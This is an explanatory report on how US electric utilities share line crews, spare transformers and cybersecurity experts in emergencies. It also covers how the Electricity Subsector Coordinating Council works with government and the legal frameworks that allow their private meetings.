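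Hourly rates from the Beryl case show the difference in price. CenterPoint's rate is an average, and each of the others comes from one sample company.

| Lineworker | Straight time | Double time |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint employee | $72 | $122 |
| Contractor that already worked for CenterPoint | $119 | $216 |
| Employee of another utility | $212 | $240 |
| Contractor brought in for the storm | $254 | $338 |

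Contractors with regular work at CenterPoint had generally won it by competitive bidding. Storm contractors sent their price lists when CenterPoint called them in, when a buyer has the least bargaining power. HasBrouck, who testified for the company, said storm contractors were the most expensive crews but necessary for a prompt recovery. CenterPoint spent $805 million of its $1.107 billion in Hurricane Beryl costs on mutual assistance and contractors.

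The Irma case was a dispute over such prices. Helmuth Schultz, an expert hired by Florida's Office of Public Counsel, proposed cutting $60.1 million from the bills of 15 contractors with high hourly rates and $4.2 million for time that crews spent waiting. He also proposed halving the bills from utilities that had lent crews, a cut of $17.8 million, because FPL had provided too little detail. That implies those bills totaled only about $36 million, while FPL spent $1.375 billion on the storm in total.

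Manuel Miranda, who had worked on FPL's storm response since 1992, replied that only the expensive contractors were left. They had supplied about 1,400 of the line workers in place before the storm, roughly a fifth of the total, and under a price cap customers would have waited for cheaper crews to become available. FPL restored power to half of its affected customers within one day of Irma, compared with five days after Hurricane Wilma in 2005. Miranda gave much of the credit to crews that were already in position, though he acknowledged that other things had changed since Wilma.

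The settlement changed how FPL accounted for $50 million of the costs and set rules for later storms. FPL must manage its contracts to avoid paying double time, and it expects crews to cover 500 miles in a 16-hour travelling day. It also agreed that it does not, and will not, "poach" contractors who are committed to another utility or form part of another utility's allocation, unless that utility consents. FPL did not admit to poaching, but the promise suggests that the temptation exists and that utilities compete for crews even when they do not compete for customers.

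A ready supply of contractors may weaken mutual assistance. Çelebi (2023), in *Substitutability in Favor Exchange*, modelled favours that several partners can provide equally well. In the model, each additional relationship is worth less than the one before, so cooperation can settle at an intermediate level. By the same reasoning, a utility that can hire contractors loses less by damaging its relationship with a neighbour, at least while contractors are available.

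### Relying on other companies' staff

A utility that keeps spare crews pays for them all year. When it lends them out, the borrower pays only for the days they are away, so other companies benefit from the crews without sharing the cost of keeping them the rest of the time. Each company therefore has a reason to employ fewer crews than the group would want.

Evidence from the years around Sandy is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. American utilities employed 61,000 line workers in June 2012, 4.1% fewer than in 1999, while the number working for contractors had doubled since 2002. The Moreland Commission, a panel that New York's governor convened after Sandy, concluded that utilities lacked the field staff to respond well to large storms. Gregg Edeson, a consultant and retired lineman, told Claims Journal that utilities were working out how many people they needed for ordinary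 work and storms, and would rely on mutual aid for rare disasters.

Some of this reduction in staff is what pooling is meant to achieve. If storms strike different places at different times, a shared reserve can be smaller than the sum of separate ones, which saves customers money. Utilities also had other reasons to cut staff, including pressure from regulators to keep rates low. Because contractors were hiring, the total number of line workers in the country may not have fallen, but more of them now worked for firms that could charge as much as utilities would pay after a hurricane.

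### The customers' bill

The borrowing utility decides how many crews to call and what to pay, mostly with its customers' money, and it takes the blame if power comes back slowly. Eversource's spokesperson told Hartford Business Journal that customers have little tolerance for outages. These incentives push a utility towards calling too many crews too early.

FPL assembled crews for Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The hurricane did not strike Florida as forecast, but the preparations cost about $238.8 million, according to South Central Florida Life's *PSC protects customer rates in FPL Hurricane Dorian agreement*. The Florida Public Service Commission found that FPL was prudent to keep the crews waiting from 1 to 5 September because the hurricane could have come ashore at any time.

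A well-managed utility can still get some value from crews it calls in for a storm that then turns away. When Hurricane Francine threatened Houston in September 2024, CenterPoint asked for about 1,600 line workers and 700 tree trimmers. While the forecast was uncertain, it had the trimmers clear 50 miles of high-risk lines. This added no cost because CenterPoint had to pay them until it released them anyway. As the storm turned towards Louisiana, CenterPoint released 1,100 line workers who were still on the road, and some went to Entergy there.

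Eversource's storm costs in Connecticut have been less restrained. Its average cost of fixing one trouble spot rose from about $3,400 in 2018 to more than $9,100 in 2023, according to the Connecticut Office of Consumer Counsel's *Consumer Counsel Statement on Unanimous Decision Cutting Eversource Storm Request* (2026). The office represents customers in rate cases, and worse storms may account for some of the rise. But the regulator agreed with parts of its criticism and cut $103.5 million from the storm costs themselves, including excessive food and lodging and a private plane that Eversource chartered to fly out a crew in 2023.

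The regulator's chairman, Thomas Wiehl, said it had to judge Eversource's decisions by the circumstances at the time, without perfect hindsight. That standard is fair to a manager who must decide before landfall, but the review is customers' only real check on the price. The regulator didn't rule on storms going back to 2018 until July 2026, after Eversource had negotiated with contractors through several more storm seasons.

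## Can transformers and cybersecurity experts be shared the same way?

Utilities have tried to extend the mutual assistance they use after storms to the largest transformers and to the computer systems that run the grid, but neither fits that model well. A borrowed line crew can start work after a short briefing and usually goes home within two weeks. A utility that gives up a spare transformer does not get it back, and a cybersecurity expert has to learn how another company's network is built before being much help.

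### Why a spare transformer is hard to lend

Large power transformers raise or lower voltage at power plants and substations. Manufacturers build them to each buyer's specifications and make too few for anyone to keep a general stock, according to a 2017 assessment by the consulting firm ICF for the Department of Energy. A utility that loses one has to order a replacement, wait for the manufacturer to design and build it, and then move it. The largest weigh hundreds of tons and are hard to move. The ESCC worked with government and other industries on a guide to moving transformers quickly by rail, road and water in an emergency.

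Grid operators can usually plan for the loss of one transformer and send power another way, but losing more than one at once is much worse. In April 2013, attackers with high-powered rifles disabled several transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility avoided a blackout, but the damage cost more than $15 million and took nearly a month to repair. Press reports at the time described a federal analysis in which the loss of certain critical substations caused an outage of 18 months or more, though some in the industry did not accept that estimate.

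The wait for a new transformer is probably longer now than it was in 2006. An agreement from that year gave a utility up to 18 months to replace a spare it had given away, which suggests roughly how long an order took at the time. In April 2026 the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council still described a "continuing supply chain crisis" in which demand for critical equipment exceeds domestic production, but it did not give a current waiting time. The government can fund new production under the Defense Production Act, but that does little for a utility that needs a replacement immediately.

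### Three ways to share one

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Edison Electric Institute created the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP), according to E&E News. Its terms appear in FERC's *Order on Application for Blanket Authorization for Transfers of Jurisdictional Facilities* (2006). As of that year, 43 companies and other organizations had signed, and they owned more than 60% of the federally regulated high-voltage network.

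Unlike the storm agreements, STEP is a binding contract to help. If terrorists destroy or disable a substation and the president declares a state of emergency, the other members must sell their spares of the right voltage to the affected company. Members must also keep a quota of spares. For each of nine voltage classes, they work out how many transformers they would need if the most vulnerable member lost its five most critical substations. That number is enough to run the member's system again, but leaves no margin if one more part fails at peak demand. Members then divide the total according to their shares of transformer capacity and of the capacity needed for repairs. If a class needs 20 spares and a company accounts for a tenth by both measures, it must keep two.

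In 2006 the members expected to buy between 21 and 31 more transformers for a total of $50 million to $75 million. Prices ranged from about $500,000 for a smaller unit to about $11 million for the largest. A company that wants to leave must give two years' notice so the others have time to replace the spares it takes with it.

The model of exchanged favours helps to explain why this agreement is binding and the storm agreements are not. A company that sells its spare transformer may be exposed for 18 months or longer, rather than two weeks, and the chance that terrorists will attack its own substations in any given year is tiny. It therefore has little reason to give up the spare in the hope of a returned favour. The quota, which has no equivalent for line workers in the storm networks, also stops a company from relying on everyone else's transformers while buying none.

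The companies designed the programme, and FERC removed legal obstacles to it before any attack. Federal law requires the commission's approval before a regulated utility sells transmission equipment worth more than $10 million. To avoid delaying a company that needs a transformer, FERC approved the compulsory sales in advance, on condition that the companies report each one within 30 days. It also let utilities ask to recover the cost of taking part without reopening all their other rates.

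STEP's main weakness is that it requires members to sell spares in only a narrow set of emergencies. Metcalf belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric, which had signed the agreement, but the president did not declare an emergency after the shooting, so no member had to sell it anything. Earthquakes and hurricanes do not trigger the requirement. Members may still sell spares voluntarily in such cases, and in 2006 FERC encouraged them to make sales compulsory in more kinds of emergency.

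SpareConnect is much looser. It is a network of contacts that a utility that has lost a transformer can use to look for another utility with a compatible spare. The two companies then settle the terms themselves, as they might for a line crew, and the owner of the spare can refuse.

Grid Assurance buys, stores and maintains transformers and circuit breakers in secure places and sells them at cost to its subscribers after a qualifying event, according to the company's own presentation. Electrical Marketing reported that qualifying events include physical attacks, cyberattacks, solar storms, earthquakes and severe weather. Grid Assurance told regulators that an emergency stockpile was the best defence against rare disasters. It had a commercial interest in that argument, though pooled spares should cost less than separate ones.

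| | STEP | SpareConnect | Grid Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the spares? | The members | Individual utilities | The company |
| When can a stricken utility count on one? | After a terrorist attack, if the president declares an emergency | Never; the owner decides | After any qualifying event, if it subscribes |
| What must a utility do in advance? | Keep its quota of spares | Join the contact network | Pay for a subscription |

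The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council's *ESCC Overview* (2019) includes all three on its crisis coordination chart, along with another equipment-sharing agreement called RESTORE. A utility can belong to more than one, and Grid Assurance presented its stockpile as a supplement to STEP.

### A pool of experts for cyberattacks

The regional storm groups had no cyber experts to lend. They shared only routine resources such as bucket trucks, line workers, poles and wires, according to *Cyber Mutual Assistance Workshop Report* (Monken, Maymi and colleagues, 2018). The report covers a workshop that the Army Cyber Institute held at West Point in March 2016 with utilities, federal agencies and researchers. The participants listed 52 skills that a team might need after a cyberattack. Thirty matched jobs in a federal list of cybersecurity work, such as analysing malicious software, and ten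 concerned the equipment that controls power plants and substations. The remaining 12 included leading a mixed team, hiring vendors quickly and recording what everyone had done. Few utilities are likely to employ people with all of these skills.

After studying destructive cyberattacks overseas and the results of exercises in North America, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) recommended a Cyber Mutual Assistance programme. *The ESCC's Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*, a council leaflet from April 2017, describes the first step as a pool of industry experts who volunteer to help one another.

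To join, a company signs a confidentiality agreement and names a coordinator, a senior employee with technical knowledge and the authority to act for the company. Membership is free. After an attack, or when the company expects one, the coordinator can ask a single member for help or send a request to all of them. Members can decline. Those that accept give short-term advice and sometimes lend staff or equipment, and the company that asked reimburses their expenses. Experts can often work remotely, which avoids the travel that makes line crews so expensive. According to the American Public Power Association's *Public Power Cyber Incident Response Playbook*, a larger utility or a joint agency can handle requests for a small town's utility but cannot make commitments for it.

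New York removed a regulatory obstacle much as FERC had for transformers. Paul (2021) reported in *New York clears gas, electric utilities to share assets during cyberattacks* that in July 2021 the state's utility regulator pre-approved equipment transfers between its large utilities and other programme members in the event of a cyberattack. Most of the state's major utilities belonged to the programme at the time, along with 155 other organizations.

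By April 2026 the programme had more than 190 members, which served over 85% of American electricity and gas customers. Most of the country's electricity providers, generally small ones, are still left out unless a joint agency represents them. Small utilities probably need the help most, since they are the least likely to have their own experts.

### A thin public record

No published account seems to describe one utility asking for emergency help through the programme and another providing it. The American Public Power Association's *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* (2026) marks the programme's tenth year and mentions briefings, alerts and requests for help, but describes no actual case. *Statement of Scott I. Aaronson* (2026), testimony given to Congress in January for the Edison Electric Institute, lists mutual assistance among the industry's defences, also without an example.

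Members could still have helped each other many times without outsiders knowing, because requests for help are confidential under the agreement. But the programme has not faced the emergency its founders had in mind. In December 2025 Ball (2025) testified for the E-ISAC, the industry's centre for sharing threat information, that no cyberattack was known to have cut off anyone's power in North America.

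Utilities have suffered serious attacks on their own computers, though. Delta-Montrose Electric Association, a small cooperative in Colorado, lost 90% of its internal network functions and many of its saved documents in an intrusion it discovered on 7 November 2021, according to WaterISAC's *Colorado Rural Electric Cooperative Suffers Ransomware Attack* (2021). The power stayed on, but the cooperative was still restoring its systems three weeks later. It is not publicly known whether other utilities helped.

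Intruders also got into the network of the town-owned utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. After federal agents visited about the intrusion, the utility's head, Lawler, first called APPA's senior vice president for grid security to ask how serious it was. The rest of the published account is mainly about working with federal officials.

### How a cyber expert differs from a line crew

Computer systems vary more from one utility to the next than poles and wires do. An outsider may know the standard office software, but the equipment that controls substations is often old and set up in ways particular to one company. Monken and colleagues cited an estimate that only 10 to 20% of companies install the security updates that control-system makers release. A wrong setting can damage a generator, and even an update can cause an outage. This is presumably why the programme treats its experts as advisers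 and leaves the host's staff in charge of the controls. The workshop recommended a standard briefing for outside helpers, and the American Public Power Association advises utilities to keep network maps and equipment lists ready. Both would help outsiders become useful sooner, but only if the host prepares them before the attack.

A cyberattack may also hit the helper next, and no forecast shows who is safe. After an attack on a neighbour, a utility may want to keep its experts at home for weeks, especially if both companies use the same software. In an assessment that Paul quoted, S&P Global Ratings noted that attackers could choose targets regardless of geography, so even a distant partner may be in danger. This is the bad case in the model of exchanged favours, because members tend to need help at the same time.

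However, a company that lends a cybersecurity expert also benefits in a way that a storm crew's employer does not, because an expert who has seen how intruders broke into another company knows what to look for at their own. The confidentiality agreement generally lets members use what they learn only for the programme, but they may also use it to respond to an actual or threatened attack on their own systems. Helping could therefore be worthwhile even for a company that never expects to ask for help.

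The host reveals far more to a cyber expert than to a line crew, which mostly sees equipment that anyone can see from the road. An expert may see network maps, unrepaired weaknesses and customers' data. The secrecy duties in the June 2016 version of the agreement cover everything members disclose, including whatever a visitor notices on a computer screen. If a court or government agency demands the information, the member must warn the others within five business days and may hand it over seven business days after the warning. A member can leave on ten days' notice, but its main duties of secrecy last another ten years. Utilities seldom compete for customers, so they probably worry less about competitors than about a leak that helps the next attacker or exposes the host to regulators and lawsuits.

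The end of a cyber emergency is much harder to recognise than the end of a storm emergency. After a storm, everyone can count the customers who are still without power, and crews leave as the number falls. Intruders who have hidden in a system once can hide again, and the American Public Power Association says that deciding whether a cyber incident has happened at all is one of the hardest parts of the work.

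The utility and the government may also disagree about when to remove an intruder. In Littleton, federal officials wanted to keep watching the intruders to learn their methods, which left the utility's network vulnerable for longer. Aaronson told Congress that an agency may ask a utility to let a threat continue for an investigation, and that current law does not adequately protect a utility that agrees. In 2017 the ESCC listed "investigation versus restoration" first among the conflicts that company executives and senior officials might have to resolve during an incident. The programme's published descriptions set no fixed limit on how long help lasts, like the 14 days for line crews, and include only an expectation that it will be short.

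## What does the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council do?

The ESCC exists partly to handle disputes like the one in Littleton, where the utility and federal agents had different goals in responding to the same intrusion and no borrowed expert could settle the disagreement. It also helps chief executives and officials get to know each other before a blackout. The council has no crews of its own and does not decide where other crews go.

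### From a recommendation to a charter

The idea came from the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a panel that advises the president. In October 2010 it recommended that the White House open a dialogue with chief executives in the electric and nuclear industries about who should do what in a rare but severe emergency. In July 2012, a group of chief executives met Energy Secretary Steven Chu and Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano, according to a brochure by the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2017). A classified briefing for the industry followed in September.

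Superstorm Sandy struck the next month. In January 2013 the executives formed a Joint Electric Executive Committee, which agreed to meet the deputy secretaries of both departments every quarter. That committee became the ESCC, which approved its first charter, the *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter*, on 5 August 2013.

The council's chief executives had started meeting before Hurricane Sandy. The four main objectives in the 2013 charter included better access to classified information and did not mention storms. After Sandy, the council took on a second job when it and DOE committed to a coordinated process for natural disasters. The combination has probably served the council well, because a coordinated attack on the grid may never come, but hurricanes come most years and give the same people regular practice at working together.

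### Who has a seat

The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council has 27 members, according to its *Electricity Sub-Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2023). Each of the three main trade associations has its chief executive on the council and appoints a co-chair from among its member utilities. These six people form the executive committee.

| Whom the members represent | Co-chairs | Association heads | Other seats | Total |
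|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned utilities (EEI) | 1 | 1 | 12 | 14 |
| Public power utilities (APPA) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Electric cooperatives (NRECA) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Electricity Canada | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| American Clean Power Association | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All members | 3 | 3 | 21 | 27 |

Investor-owned utilities hold a bare majority of the seats, although they serve about two-thirds of American customers. The majority may not matter much, because the charter contains no voting rule for members, though it mentions non-voting advisers, and it encourages members to voice their disagreements.

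Each association's chief executive chooses the utilities that represent its members, and there are no term limits. Duane Highley, who runs a cooperative that supplies power to other cooperatives, was a co-chair in 2016 and was still on the executive committee in April 2026. The roster that month included the heads of Duke Energy, Southern Company, and Wakefield's municipal gas and light department.

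In 2013, the council had 30 members and a single chair, which rotated among the three kinds of utility every two years. NERC and the regional grid operators also had seats, but under the 2023 charter they can take part only as advisers.

Membership is voluntary, and no federal agency regulates the council. Its charter calls it a "non-advocacy" body, so it should not lobby. But the charter also has it advise the government on how policies would affect the industry, which is close to lobbying. Its secretariat is staffed by employees of the three trade associations, which do lobby.

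The council has to meet only once a year, though its co-chairs can call a meeting at short notice in a national emergency. Much of the work between meetings falls to people less senior than the chief executives. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2016) described a group of chief operating officers, chief information officers and other executives who spoke by phone every month and set up teams to carry out what the chief executives had agreed.

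The 2023 charter restricts these teams to matters that need chief executives or senior officials and that no other organization is handling. Wildfire is one example. Power lines cross a lot of federal land, and utilities need permission to clear trees there. A council working group has worked with the U.S. Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management on quicker procedures for maintaining power line corridors and entering them during a fire.

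### The government's side

The council's counterpart is the Energy Sector Government Coordinating Council. A DOE assistant secretary chairs it, and the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is co-chair. Its other members include FERC, FEMA, the FBI, the Defense Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the national association of state utility regulators and three Canadian bodies. One of its purposes is to give the industry a single point of contact, so that a utility with a problem in an emergency does not have to work out which agency can solve it.

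The group has little formal power. According to the charter of the Energy Sector Government Coordinating Council (2019), members take no votes, and nothing the group does binds any agency. If utilities need a rule relaxed, the agency responsible for it must agree. Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order a power plant to run, but neither council can issue such an order. The councils' role is limited to getting requests to the right official quickly.

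### A crisis under the Playbook

The ESCC Playbook sets out what the council's members and the industry's operating organizations do in normal times and in crises. The American Public Power Association's *Attachment C Coordination Meetings & Agendas* (2024) shows how this works for municipal utilities in a large storm.

Each day, APPA's national coordinator usually holds a call with the state coordinators who find crews. They go through the number of customers without power and any requests that nobody has been able to meet. The coordinator also represents public power on several other calls:

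- a call between the council's chief executives;
- a call on which industry and government agree on their joint effort and public message;
- a call with the finance and telecommunications industries;
- three FEMA calls, for response agencies, for businesses and for press officers.

The coordinator then reports back during the state coordinators' call, whose agenda includes a summary of the previous day's council calls with DOE. A problem in one town can therefore reach senior officials, and an answer can come back, within a day or two. This depends heavily on one person, the coordinator or a deputy, attending seven kinds of call.

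The 2017 brochure lists what chief executives and senior officials decide, and slides the council presented in 2019 show what they leave to the industry's operating programmes. The examples below illustrate this division.

| Problem | Who deals with it |
|---|---|
| Three utilities want the same line crews | Regional groups, the national allocation team, and the public power and cooperative coordinators |
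| A substation has lost a transformer | STEP, SpareConnect and Grid Assurance |
| A utility has found unfamiliar malicious software | The E-ISAC and Cyber Mutual Assistance |
| Repair trucks need a waiver from a transport rule | Chief executives and senior officials |
| Crews need police protection, or a way past a closed road | Chief executives and senior officials |
| Investigators want to preserve evidence at a substation that a utility wants to repair | Chief executives and senior officials |
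| A hospital system and a military base both want power first | Chief executives and senior officials |
| A governor and a utility announce different restoration dates | Chief executives and senior officials |

Most problems like those in the lower half never reach the council. A requesting company in the Southeast, for instance, asks state officials for trucking exemptions itself. The chief executives step in when the ordinary request has failed or when several agencies must agree. They can commit their companies' money and staff immediately, which an emergency manager usually can't.

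### The Covid-19 team

Lending crews could not protect utilities from the pandemic, because the virus threatened every utility at once and a travelling crew could carry it. Utilities were particularly worried about their control centres and power plants, where they can't easily replace specialized staff who fall ill.

Early in 2020 the council set up a temporary "tiger team" of more than 300 volunteers from electricity, gas and nuclear companies, Canadian utilities, independent power producers, the E-ISAC and the federal government. Within days the team produced the first of ten versions of a guide for utilities. Other industries later adapted the guide, and organizations abroad translated it.

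The council also held calls with senior officials twice a week, according to Daily Energy Insider's *ESCC crucial link between government, electric power industry during COVID-19 crisis*. Its working groups focused on keeping control centres and power plants running, getting crews into quarantined areas, lending crews safely, and coping with supply shortages. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention took part, although utilities seldom deal with either.

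The authorities controlled access to quarantined areas, so it made sense for senior people to raise it with them, but each utility could decide for itself whether to follow the guide. Sharing the guide also took little from the utilities, since a company that tells another how it protects its control room can still use the procedure itself. In the model of exchanged favours, this makes the helper's cost, c, close to zero, so helping is worthwhile even when everyone is in trouble.

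It is hard to say how much the team achieved. The council reports wide praise for the guide but gives no figures on how many utilities changed their practice because of it. American utilities kept the power on through the pandemic, but so did most utilities in countries without such a council.

### The exercises

Every two years, NERC's E-ISAC runs an exercise called GridEx. Utilities and their partners practise from their own sites for a combined cyber and physical attack, adapting a common scenario to their own systems. Executives and officials then work through the policy problems in a separate session.

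The most recent exercise, GridEx VIII, took place in November 2025. Its scenario involved a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement*. NERC released its findings on 2 March 2026. NERC recommended that military installations in the United States and Canada work with the industry to establish how much electricity critical defence sites need and what could interrupt their supply, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*.

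NERC also recommended that the ESCC and the reliability coordinators communicate better. Reliability coordinators are the control centres that oversee the high-voltage network across large regions, and they can order other operators to act. If an attack were spreading, they would be the first to know what was failing. The exercise therefore found weak communication between the council's chief executives and the people who would be running the grid, more than 12 years after the council's first charter.

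GridEx VII, in November 2023, involved more than 15,000 people from about 250 organizations, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. It ended with a day-long executive session in Washington, which produced recommendations on keeping voice and data links working, running the system during long wholesale market disruptions, and improving coordination between industry and the American and Canadian governments. Daily Energy Insider reported that participants met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations, and that several companies had already begun to carry some of them out.

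Both exercises revealed communication problems, though between different people. Finding such problems is a reason to hold exercises, and NERC deserves credit for publishing unflattering results. But recommendations are not evidence that the response to a real attack would be any better. The next test will be GridEx IX, in 2027.

### Absent customers and missing measurements

Customers eventually pay for most of what utilities spend on security, but consumer advocates such as Florida's Office of Public Counsel have no seats on the council. All 27 seats belong to companies that own or operate parts of the grid and to their trade associations. The charter's long list of possible advisers includes fuel suppliers and equipment manufacturers but not consumer groups, although the council could invite them.

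The industry can reasonably reply that cooperatives belong to their customers, that public power utilities answer to local voters, and that together they hold ten of the seats. The council cannot raise anyone's bill. An investor-owned utility that buys equipment after a council discussion still has to justify the cost to its state commission, where consumer advocates can object. State regulators are also represented on the government's side. Telling more people about weaknesses in the grid would also increase the risk of a leak.

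The complaint that outsiders cannot evaluate the council is harder to answer. The charter requires its subgroups to have clear goals, deliverables and end dates but does not require the council to publish the results. The number of crews, the weather and the money spent all help explain why power comes back quickly after a hurricane. Nobody has shown how much longer the repairs would have taken without the chief executives' calls.

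The council's strongest endorsement comes from NIAC, which called it a model for how other industries could work with government, according to the council's own list of initiatives (Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, 2017). The praise may be fair, but it is not independent, because NIAC had proposed the dialogue between industry and government and a NIAC member sat on the council's steering committee at the time.

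Evaluation is even harder because the council meets with officials in private. That privacy depended on a legal exemption that the federal government abolished in March 2025.

### Why a private meeting needs an exemption

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a group that advises the federal government must generally announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. An official can talk to one company in private, but several companies that give joint advice may count as an advisory committee. An agency can close a meeting for certain reasons, such as protecting classified information, but it has to justify the closure and normally give notice. These rules do not suit a conference call during an attack, and utilities would not want to discuss their most vulnerable substations in a meeting that an attacker could attend.

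The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) solved this in March 2006 by creating the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempting it from the Act, as DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023) explains. CIPAC served mainly as a legal framework that allowed industry councils such as the ESCC to hold closed meetings with their government counterparts.

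Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended CIPAC along with several other advisory bodies, including the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. DHS's formal notice was dated 12 March 2025. Two days later, CISA told members on a call that it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name", according to Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. CISA also said publicly that the industry councils' own work would continue.

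CISA was right in a narrow sense, because the ESCC governs itself and its members need nobody's permission to talk to each other. But they lost protection for meetings that included government officials. Smart Cities Dive reported that several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government. The representatives did not identify the sectors or the issues, so it is not clear whether electricity was affected.

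The ESCC's April 2026 account of its work does not mention CIPAC, which still had no replacement. It describes industry and government as working together "seamlessly" after natural disasters. That is plausible for storms, because utilities already publish most of what officials need to know, such as the number of customers without power. The loss of CIPAC probably affected discussions of unrepaired weaknesses more.

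### What replaced it

DHS took almost 16 months to replace the framework. It had plans by the beginning of 2026, but turmoil in its leadership delayed them, and it published the notice on 1 July. The new framework is called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

| | CIPAC (2006 to March 2025) | ANCHOR-CI (from July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
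| Exempt from the open-meeting law? | Yes | Yes |
| Liability protections? | Yes, according to Smart Cities Dive | No |
| Who chooses the industry members? | The industry councils, which governed themselves | CISA approves proposed members and can appoint others |
| How long does it last? | Two years at a time, renewable | Two years at a time, renewable |
| What kinds of council does it cover? | Mainly one for each sector, with some that cut across sectors | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional councils |

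Some commentary on ANCHOR-CI has focused on features that CIPAC also had. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presented the exemption from transparency law as a key change, but CIPAC had the same exemption. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, was concerned about the limited terms, but DHS had also renewed CIPAC for two years at a time, and CIPAC ended despite its last renewal.

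The absence of the old liability protections is a real change. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health industry's information-sharing centre, told Smart Cities Dive that companies had relied on them to speak candidly about their vulnerabilities. A utility that admits a weakness in front of officials may worry that a regulator will penalize it or that customers will use the admission in a lawsuit after a blackout, and its lawyers will probably advise it to say less.

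CISA's power over membership may matter as much to the ESCC. Under the council's charter, the heads of the trade associations choose who represents their members. CISA could use its new power to add people the associations would not have chosen, which might address some of the complaints that customers are absent from the council. It could also keep out companies that criticize the government. Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the notice did not specify how the agency's director would choose members or what say other agencies would have. DOE is the relevant agency for electricity.

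*CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was still setting up the new structure in September 2026. The ESCC does not seem to have announced how it will fit into it.

### Protection for the information itself

A separate law covers some of what companies share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other. Such a sign might be the address of a server that an attacker is using. The law is narrower than CIPAC's protections were, since a frank discussion of which substations would be hardest to replace involves no cyber threat indicator at all. (People in the field call the law "CISA 2015", although the agency called CISA is something else.)

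The law expired at the end of September 2025, and its protections lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, in government funding laws, and the current extension runs out on 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 2 November that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

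The main obstacle to a long-term renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for it. Renewal has support from both parties, but Paul will back it only if it also bars the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

The uncertainty has done less damage than the industry's warnings might suggest. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged other organizations from starting. If he is right, legal protection matters most before companies trust each other. Daniel also wants Congress to update the law's definitions for AI, for example to cover distillation attacks,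 in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

### The companies' own alliance

In February 2026, while DHS was still working on a replacement for CIPAC, some of the largest infrastructure companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Four of its nine initial members were electricity companies: Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. The others came from finance and telecommunications. The three industries had already cooperated for over a decade through a Tri-Sector Executive Working Group. Tom Fanning, a former co-chair of the ESCC, chaired the alliance's executive committee at its launch.

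According to Utility Dive, the founders complained that the government was withdrawing from its old partnerships and that each industry still planned mostly for its own emergencies. The tri-sector group's exercises had shown that plans for a single hurricane were of little use when a disaster and a major cyberattack happened together. Utilities direct repairs over telephone networks, which themselves need electricity.

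The alliance's executive director, Michele Guido, who works for Southern Company, wants a "national response event protocol" that would settle in advance who makes the key decisions for infrastructure companies in a crisis affecting several industries. Utilities already use the term for pooling crews. The alliance also planned regional trials of incident response and service restoration, and was working with CISA to extend the agency's guides to cyber incidents across sectors.

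Companies can do only part of this alone. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, said such alliances could move faster than government but lacked its intelligence and the antitrust protection companies had under the old arrangements. Ben Flatgard of JPMorgan Chase, the alliance's chairman at the time, agreed that it needed the government's help.

By 29 September 2026 the alliance had nearly fifty companies from six sectors, and its chair was Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase (Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, 2026). Six of the chief executives it listed were also on the ESCC's April roster: those of American Electric Power, Consolidated Edison, Duke Energy, Edison International, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. Unlike the ESCC, the alliance openly includes influencing public policy among its aims. It also aims to understand the cyber risks that large language models create and to fix the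 vulnerabilities. Its technology members include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which build AI models and now plan for emergencies alongside grid companies.

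## How well has mutual assistance worked after big storms?

Anyone can track how many customers are without power after a storm and how quickly that number falls. Utilities and their trade associations also announce how many workers they have sent. These numbers allow a rough comparison of five storms, though outsiders can't easily tell what calls between chief executives achieved.

| Storm | Customers without power | Workers sent | Time to restore about 90% | Time to restore everyone |
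|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina, August 2005 | – | More than 46,000 | – | – |
| Sandy, October 2012 | About 10 million | Tens of thousands, from 80 companies | – | – |
| Irma in Florida, September 2017 | 6.7 million | More than 60,000, shared with other states | FPL: half in 1 day | – |
| Winter Storm Fern, January 2026 | More than 1 million | More than 65,000, from at least 44 states | 8 days | Nashville: 12 days to reach 99% |
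| Isaias, October 2026 | About 950,000 | – | Alabama Power: 95% in 36 hours. FPL: over 85% in 3 days | Alabama Power: 5 days |

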